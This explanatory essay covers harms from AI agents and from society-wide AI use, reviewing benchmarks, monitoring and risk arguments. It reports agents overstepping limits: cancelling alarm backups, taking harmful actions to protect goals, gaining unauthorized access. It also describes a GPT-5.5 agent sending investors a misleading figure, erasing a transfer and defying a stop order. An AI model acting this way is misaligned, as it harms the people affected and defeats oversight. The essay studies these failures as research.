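When a system acts directly, no employee has to carry out a harmful instruction, so no employee has a chance to object. The effects can also reach people who have never used the system. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) adds that a filter can often stop harmful text before it reaches anything else, whereas an action may be hard to reverse.

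### Twelve permitted changes

Suppose a charity runs an alarm service for older people who live alone. Someone who falls presses a pendant, which calls an operator over the landline. If the landline fails, the pendant calls over a mobile connection, and if that fails too, it texts a warden who lives nearby. The manager tells an agent to cut running costs by 10% and lets it change any setting or subscription that costs less than £200 a month.

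Over three weeks the agent makes twelve changes, all within its permissions. Eight are harmless, such as cancelling unused software licences. The other four are:

- It cancels the mobile connection, because the landline rarely fails.
- It turns off the texts, because wardens have hardly ever received one.
- It replaces the daily test call with a monthly one.
- It deletes call records after 7 days instead of 90.

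Suppose the landline fails for one call in 100, the mobile connection and the text each fail one time in 50, and these failures are independent. The service handles 1,000 calls a year.

| Backups left | Chance that a call reaches nobody | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile connection and text | 1 in 250,000 | Once in 250 years |
| Only one of them | 1 in 5,000 | Once in 5 years |
| Neither | 1 in 100 | 10 times a year |

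A reviewer who considered either cancellation by itself would expect one unanswered call every five years, which would be correct if the other backup remained. With both cancelled, ten calls a year go unanswered. Less frequent testing makes this worse because a broken landline could go unnoticed for weeks, and the shorter records make missed calls harder to trace.

### When safe steps add up

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) formally defines this kind of failure as safety drift, which occurs when every action *a*ₜ passes a safety check in its immediate context but the whole sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ breaks a safety rule. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails the summary with the raw data included.

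Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office tasks. At each step, they tracked the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. They recorded violations in every run of the research and communication tasks and in 80% of the data-handling runs, but in only 3% to 4% of the programming and system administration runs.

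One monitor that estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps caught 36 of 38 violations and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step with no memory of the others caught 20 and raised 13 false alarms.

These numbers probably overstate how well the monitor works, because it classifies steps by much the same rules the researchers used to label violations. The rules are based mostly on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the files were, and don't distinguish an email containing private data from one containing a properly cleaned summary. That may also help explain the 100% violation rate in communication tasks. The experiment gives some support to tracking an agent's history, but it doesn't show how often agents leak data.

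Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from their model, in which a violation is always possible later and nothing can undo it. If each step has an independent chance *p* of causing a violation, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 1% after ten steps and 63% after a thousand. An error rate that seems tolerable in a short task may therefore not be tolerable in a long one.

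### Misuse, overreach and side effects

Agents can cause harm in three situations that call for different safeguards. The examples again come from the alarm service.

| Situation | Example | Most relevant safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: a user directs the agent to do harm | A dishonest employee has it email pendant users to obtain their bank details | Refusing the task |
| Overreach: the agent exceeds what the user authorized | The manager asks it to cancel one mobile contract and it cancels them all | Limiting permissions and asking when unsure |
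| Side effect: an authorized task has harmful results | The agent makes the twelve changes | Checking their combined effect |

An agent that refuses every malicious request could still make the twelve changes, because the manager's request was reasonable. Permission limits might not help either, since the agent stayed within them. The rules for labelling agents' actions in *StepGuard* (2026) similarly distinguish between harmful intent, authorized scope and side effects, and they don't treat an action as unsafe just because it involves a sensitive tool.

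### Testing for misuse

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Each task has four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, which makes 440 versions. An agent needs between two and eight different tools to complete a task. The tools are simulated, so the agent's actions don't affect the real world.

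AgentHarm scores the whole task from 0 to 1. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a supplier of fake passports and order one. The scoring program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, emailed the right address and asked for the right passport. Completing only some of these steps earns partial credit. Another language model judges narrow points, such as what the agent requests in the email, but doesn't decide the overall score.

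This gives more information than counting refusals, since an agent that accepts a task but fails at it does less harm than one that completes it. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that a run counts as a refusal if the agent refuses at any point. An agent that ordered the passport and then objected would therefore be recorded as having refused, but the steps it had completed would still count towards its harm score.

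The original results are now dated. Among models from 2024, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the malicious tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) tested seven models on 208 AgentHarm scenarios and found that some still refused almost nothing. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested nine phone-operating agents, including ones based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a separate set of misuse tasks. Most of the agents rarely refused, and they succeeded more often at misuse that looks ordinary, such as online fraud.

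Extra safeguards can also stop legitimate work. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tested several defences on AgentHarm, and all of them substantially increased refusals of the harmless tasks.

AgentHarm's requests are openly malicious and arrive in a single message, but a real user can spread a harmful plan over several ordinary requests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a founder who was closing his company and had moved $35,000 to his own account. He asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money remained, using a figure that omitted the $35,000. The company's files included a lawyer's instruction not to send any figure before she approved it. The agent sent the figure anyway, wrote a friendly reply to an investor who questioned the amount, and removed the transfer from a spreadsheet. It refused only when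 the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

In another run, GPT-5.5 recognized the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop. The warning may have protected them, but it was overreach. If the agent had misread the accounts, it could have spread a false accusation. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so these cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

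### Testing for overreach and side effects

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether agents do more than the user authorized. For each of 201 office tasks, the researchers specified which changes the user had allowed. If *W* is the set of changes the agent made and *A* is the set of allowed changes, including routine bookkeeping, the unauthorized changes are

*D* = *W* \ *A*

meaning everything in *W* that isn't in *A*. If a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and it also comments on the company's internal record of the outage, the comment belongs to *D*.

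Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects visible outside the organization.

Agents did worst when the request was ambiguous, for example when the user asked them to forward an email and two messages matched the description. They acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs, although they were instructed to ask.

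Overall, 12.8% of successful runs also included an unauthorized change. That figure includes runs on ambiguous tasks, which the benchmark automatically counts as successful because they have no goal to check. On the clear tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The benchmark also measures whether agents stay within their authorization, not whether they cause harm, and some unauthorized changes, such as an unwanted comment on an internal record, may do none.

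*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where the required route included a harmful action. Open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks when they didn't reason first, and in 17.5% to 51.9% when they did. Nearly all the models completed more than 90% of the matching harmless tasks, so inability to do the work doesn't fully explain the lower rates with reasoning.

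A separate group of proprietary models did much less harm, but three of the five completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless tasks. An agent that does less will also cause fewer side effects, so safety scores should be reported with a measure of useful work. Stating the hazard explicitly eliminated the remaining harm from these models, which suggests they often failed to connect the relevant information without help. *ClashBench* (2026) addresses another side effect, in which an agent completes a harmless task by interfering with other useful work on the same machine.

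### Harmful actions to protect a goal

An agent may also take a harmful action that nobody requested because it would otherwise fail at its assigned goal. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) pairs 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 such conflicts. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms fall into six categories, each with three levels of severity. For sabotage, the levels are interrupting a test service for ten minutes, halting a software release for a day and disabling a hospital's patient monitors for an hour.

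They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. When it had to choose between the harm and losing the goal, a simple formula predicted much of its behaviour:

*M* = α + β*G* − γ*H*

*M* is the model's leaning towards the harmful choice, *G* is how important it rated the goal in separate comparisons, and *H* is how severe it rated the harm. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the data. The formula explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important, and less willing when the harm was more severe.

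The model also chose harm more often when it had to issue its next action as a command to a tool than when it described the action in a sentence. In 94 of these conflicts set in fictional scenarios, it chose harm in 73.8% of responses when issuing commands and 47.8% when describing actions. A test that only asks a model what it would do could therefore underestimate how often it chooses harm as an agent.

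Jaipersaud and Creager then placed the same conflicts in a simulated mailbox, with 1,880 runs for each version.

| What the agent had to work out | Runs ending in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option | 45.3% |
| Which action would protect the goal | 25.4% |
| The facts as well, by searching the mailbox | 2.8% |

The 2.8% rate is low partly because the agent neither took the harmful action nor refused it in 84% of those runs. In the 16% where it reached a decision, it chose the harmful action about 18% of the time (0.028 ÷ 0.16). If a more capable agent always reached a decision and chose harm in the same proportion, its rate would be about 18%, six times as high. This is not a forecast, because a more capable agent might also refuse more often.

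The results come from one fairly old model, and an action counted as harmful isn't always wrong. One of the 252 pairs is a choice between a ten-minute interruption to a test service and a hundred deaths, and most people would accept the interruption. A single rate for all the conflicts doesn't distinguish that choice from disabling patient monitors to finish a weekly report on time.

### Reviewing the whole sequence

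Agents have also exceeded their limits outside simulated tests. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited internal use acted on an outside site without permission.

OpenAI says that many safeguards were designed to approve or block individual actions, and that this is no longer enough when a model works for hours or days. The company added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

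To test new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI ran this test itself, on failures it already knew about, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep their behaviour within bounds.

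A monitor has to recognize harm and intervene in time. *PASTABench* (2026) marks the first observable sign of risk in each of 1,139 sequences, and the point after which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In the alarm service, the first sign might be the cancelled mobile connection. A monitor would still be in time if it objected when the agent was about to turn off the texts, but too late if it waited for an unanswered call.

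### Permissions, confirmation and recovery

Permission limits restrict what an agent can do even if it misjudges the situation. The charity could let its agent see the pendant settings without changing them. But limits on single actions don't control their combined effect, and the £200 limit on each subscription did not protect the backups. A better rule would require at least one working backup at all times.

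Asking a person to confirm every action becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each confirmation takes five seconds, someone must spend almost three hours a day approving them. If the agent asks only about the 1% that can't be undone, approval takes less than two minutes, and the person is more likely to read each request.

That approach misses some harm because a reversible action can have irreversible consequences. The manager can turn the texts back on with a click, so a rule about irreversible steps would let the agent turn them off and would apply only to the deletion of call records. Confirmation requests should therefore also cover changes to safety equipment and describe the combined result. "This removes the last backup" is much more useful to the manager than "Turn off texts?"

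To recover, the charity would need to already have a record of every change, the previous settings and a person who can restore them without the agent's help. It could restore the mobile connection quickly, but that wouldn't help someone who had already fallen and got no answer. The charity could delay any change to the alarms by a week, which would give the manager time to notice that both backups were about to disappear.

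## Harms that appear only across a whole society

Millions of people and thousands of organizations can each make a sensible decision to use AI, and together end up with a result that harms them as a group. The alarm charity could find the changes that removed its backups by reading its agent's log, but no similar log exists for a whole society.

### Harm to a group and the sum of harms to its members

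Suppose a town council asks residents what to do with an empty site, and 1,000 of them write in. Without chatbots, their letters would contain 60 different ideas. With chatbots, each resident sends a clearer and better argued letter than they could have written alone, but together the letters contain only 15 different ideas, because many residents got the same suggestions. The council may never hear the idea that would have suited the town best.

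This harm is society-wide because it sets back the interests of a group, even if no member notices it in their own life. Someone who checked the letters one at a time would find only improvements, because the loss of variety is visible only when the letters are compared.

Harms that appear only across a whole society are different from a large number of individual harms. If bad advice from a chatbot causes 200 extra strokes in a country, each stroke harms a particular patient, and the national total is just the sum of those harms.

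A group can also lose its protection against rare failures when all its members use the same AI model. Suppose ten hospitals use AI to sort emergency patients, and each hospital's system fails on one day in 1,000. If the hospitals use ten different systems that fail independently, ambulances can almost certainly go somewhere else, since the chance of all ten failing on the same day is 1 in 10³⁰. If they share one model that fails everywhere at once, the whole region loses its systems about once every three years. Each hospital has the same number of failures in both cases, so checking hospitals one by one would not reveal the added risk.

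Homogenization, the process by which a body of work or thought grows more alike, is a harm only where the group needed the variety. Sameness can also be useful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of gradual AI risk scenarios, mentions that American railways had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before one became the standard.

### Better stories that resemble one another

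In the best-known experiment on homogenization, people wrote short stories online, and some of them got story ideas from a language model (Doshi and Hauser, 2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*). Evaluators found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But these stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

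Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group loses. Suppose each of 100 writers gains 5 points by using AI, but each writer who uses it takes 0.1 points from each of the 100 writers, including herself, because readers tire of similar stories. A writer who starts using AI gains 5 points and loses only 0.1 from her own use, so she benefits from starting. If all 100 writers use it, each gains 5 points but loses 10.

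The experiment supports the two main claims, that individual writers gain and that their work becomes more alike. It doesn't establish that the loss is larger than the gain, because a similarity score doesn't measure how much readers value variety. If each user made each of the others lose 0.02 points instead of 0.1, every writer would end up 3 points better off.

The result also may not apply to every way of using AI. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* argues that the effects depend on the user's expertise, the task and how much the user relies on the output. It also cites a meta-analysis in which the benefits of human–AI collaboration varied widely.

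### Similar answers from different models

If writers used different models, their stories might stay varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models give different answers. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They reported detailed results for 25 of them.

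The researchers compared answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar lists, and two nearly identical answers have a similarity score close to 1. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to sell the same phone case.

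Jiang and colleagues don't establish why this happens, but they identify one possible contributor. They had 25 people rate each answer and compared these ratings with the scores of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The scores matched people's ratings less closely when several answers were about equally good. Training on such scores could push a model to favour one good answer over others.

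Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a language and are roughly the same length, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72.

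Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data, even though that data used a setting meant to increase variety. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but the gap between the two results is still substantial.

The two groups also disagree about the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and reported two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them, a weaver in 13.6%, and a scattering of other images. A river appeared in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original study's models. These results correct the description of two clusters, but they still show little variety. A better defence of the models is that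 time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Neither study has a usable human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people might choose that metaphor about as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from online workers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. If they were right, it is already becoming hard to find out how people write without AI.

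Both studies measured what models write, so they can't show whether repeated exposure makes human thought more uniform, as Jiang and colleagues fear.

### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Less variety is a fairly mild harm by itself. Some researchers argue that many mild or moderate harms could together cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive.

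*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks, whose outcomes may be equally bad. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up until society can't recover from an ordinary crisis.

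The accumulative argument has five premises:

1. Many AI systems cause limited disruptions in different parts of society.
2. Each disruption spreads to the institutions connected to it, though not to all of society at once.
3. Disruptions from different sources make one another worse. For example, a government will struggle to calm a banking panic if deepfakes have taught people to distrust official statements.
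4. These disruptions weaken society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover.
5. Beyond some threshold, a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have weakened society for years, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people can't agree on what is happening, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment, so it shows how the premises fit together but is not evidence that they are true.

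The argument depends mostly on its premise about resilience. Suppose AI adds 2 points of damage to a society each year, and the society repairs 20% of its existing damage. Like the effect of repeated chatbot replies, the damage levels off, here at 10 points (2 ÷ 0.2). If the threshold is 30, the society never reaches it. But if the damage has weakened courts, newspapers and regulators so much that the repair rate drops to 5%, the limit rises to 40, and the society crosses the threshold about 22 years later, even though AI adds no more damage each year than before. On this account, whether AI harms are accumulating matters less than whether they are impairing society's ability to fix them.

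One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

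The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real, and that researchers can use a theory that acknowledges it to decide what to monitor. That is fair as a research plan, but she does not try to locate the thresholds, which she considers outside the paper's scope, and she says that models of the feedback still need checking against history and experiments. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, but climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and there is no agreed unit for the resilience of a society. The hypothesis therefore describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing how likely it is.

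It offers a reason to take social harms more seriously than their immediate size suggests, and in this respect supports the trajectory neglect thesis. Li, Jiang and Liu also note that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe, so the same case can involve both slow harm and a sudden event.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Even without a collapse, people could gradually lose control of their institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike. A less obvious reason is that these institutions can't function without people's work and cooperation.

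In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies need workers, and they have reason to please them as customers because workers have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas need people to spread them, so a culture that destroyed its own members would usually disappear with them.

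If AI does people's work more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Suppose taxes on people's work fund 70% of a government's budget. If a tenth of workers strike, the government loses about 7% of its revenue during the strike. If taxes on AI profits later replace most of this money, so that taxes on work fund only 10% of the budget, the same strike costs the government about 1%. Everyone can still vote, but between elections the government has less reason to worry about what people want.

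Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens' consent. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, although it already had strong institutions and kept taxing its citizens.

People as a whole could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its owner asks. Competition drives this process. A company that insists on human review may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI in its armed forces may fear one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the replacement.

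Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over what the economy produces or what their governments do. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Both differ from situational disempowerment, which concerns a single user's beliefs, values and actions.

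Institutions might keep one another in check. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share the money with the public. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem to the government, because people who live on government payments depend heavily on its goodwill. Influence between institutions can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. We therefore can't assume that checks will work, but they sometimes do. Many countries eventually banned tobacco advertising and taxed tobacco heavily.

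### Whether societies would correct themselves

Jedlička mainly objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, and treat people as onlookers. But people who feel threatened by a technology often organize against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organize than workers in earlier waves of automation.

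The complaint is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries, and she considers that citizens might resist surveillance, though in her example governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, but expect that governments could use AI to predict and suppress it.

Resistance doesn't guarantee correction, either. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. He also expects AI to bring serious social conflict, possibly between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside. He suggests that fear of a coming breakthrough could disrupt society before the breakthrough arrives, a disruption he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but the future could still be dangerous.

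Jedlička's stronger point is that countries differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is global and permanent. But the European Union, the United States and China have very different laws and institutions, and Jedlička expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and with different results. If one country kept its people influential and prosperous, others could copy it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this country might fall behind its competitors before they copied it. Which of them is right depends largely on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep humans involved, and neither paper measures this.

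Loyal and competent assistants might also strengthen people's influence. Suppose a group of tenants has two weeks to respond to a 400-page plan to demolish their building. An assistant could find the plan's weak points, explain the tenants' rights and draft an objection. Once, only the developer could afford that kind of help. If millions of people had such assistants, they might hold institutions to account better than people do today.

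Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this argument, since their own proposals include AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with AI-run competitors. But they say it isn't enough for each system to serve its user. The developer will have assistants too, possibly better ones, and even a well-drafted objection won't make the council depend on the tenants' taxes. The disagreement is about whether people's influence comes mainly from being heard, which an assistant can help with a great deal, or from being needed.

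### What could be measured

Researchers can't test a whole civilization, but they can track some of the changes these arguments predict. Kulveit and colleagues propose several of the indicators in the table.

| Question | Possible indicator | What researchers have so far | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are outputs growing alike? | Number of distinct ideas in answers to the same request | Measurements by Jiang and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues | No reliable human comparison |
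| Does the economy still need people's work? | Labour's share of income, with AI's share counted separately | A long record for labour; a proposal for AI | Many things besides AI affect it |
| Who makes decisions? | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | A proposal | Human approval can be a formality |
| Can citizens follow the law? | Complexity of legislation | A proposal | Laws were complex before AI |
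| Would many services fail together? | Number of independent models in use | Similarity scores give a first hint | Different models can share faults |

Counting ideas or models is harder than it sounds, because one may dominate. Schaeffer and colleagues use an "effective number":

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of each idea, and Σ means the sum over all ideas. Applied to models, the formula gives 4 if four models each have a quarter of the market. If one has 85% and the other three have 5% each, it gives only 1.8. Even a result of 4 would be too high if the models made the same mistakes.

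The result also depends on which answers researchers count. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.23 for metaphors about time. The number fell to 1.86 when they counted only answers that gave a single metaphor, because much of the variety came from a few models that listed several.

The share of decisions made by humans is also hard to measure. A benefits officer who approves 500 AI recommendations a day is recorded as the decision-maker whether or not she reads them. An auditor could check by slipping 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into her queue each month. If she caught 18, she would still be exercising judgment, but if she caught only 2, the AI would effectively be making the decisions.

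Long-term panels, which question the same people or organizations repeatedly over several years, could show whether influence or variety declines as AI use grows. But they need a comparison group, and every large country is adopting AI. Researchers could draw on Jedlička's point about different speeds and compare places that adopt AI early with those that adopt it late, though early adopters also differ in wealth, education and much else.

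For smaller questions, an experiment would be better. Researchers could randomly choose 20 of 40 towns to offer residents a chatbot for writing to the council, then count the distinct ideas each council received. Society-level evidence is expensive mainly because the harm is to the town, so this experiment would have only 40 observations even if 40,000 residents took part.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

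Changing how people or companies prompt a model has the most direct evidence as a way to make its answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their requests for metaphors, such as asking the model to avoid clichés or to choose something most models wouldn't. All five raised the measured variety of the answers. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

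The number of ideas rose much less clearly. The effective number went from 3.34 to about 4, which could be chance, and more answers were too vague or unusual to classify. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't establish whether the answers were good. Still, a company could add such an instruction to its product without users having to do anything.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that using several models may reduce sameness less than people expect. They also recommend training models to preserve variety, but Schaeffer and colleagues object that the paper doesn't test such training. A good trial would repeat Doshi and Hauser's experiment with story ideas from varied models or prompts, and check whether the stories still improve in quality without becoming more alike.

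Governments could address the loss of influence more directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may do alone, or preventing them from owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues suggest all of these rules but expect them to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. They report no trial of such rules. A rule could also require the benefits officer's signature without ensuring that she pays attention to what she signs, and deskilling could leave her unable to recognize a bad recommendation.

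*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to disaster, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford the basics. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI is in use, through managing its integration and meeting people's needs. Taxing AI revenue could pay for those needs and subsidize human work. Such payments could prevent poverty, but they wouldn't restore the bargaining power people had as workers.

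Kasirzadeh recommends different oversight for each kind of existential risk. For decisive risk, she wants central control of the most advanced AI, similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. These bodies would have to act without knowing where any threshold lies, but some precautions make sense wherever it is. A regulator could require the ten hospitals to keep a second system from a different supplier and test both on the same difficult cases to check that they don't fail together.
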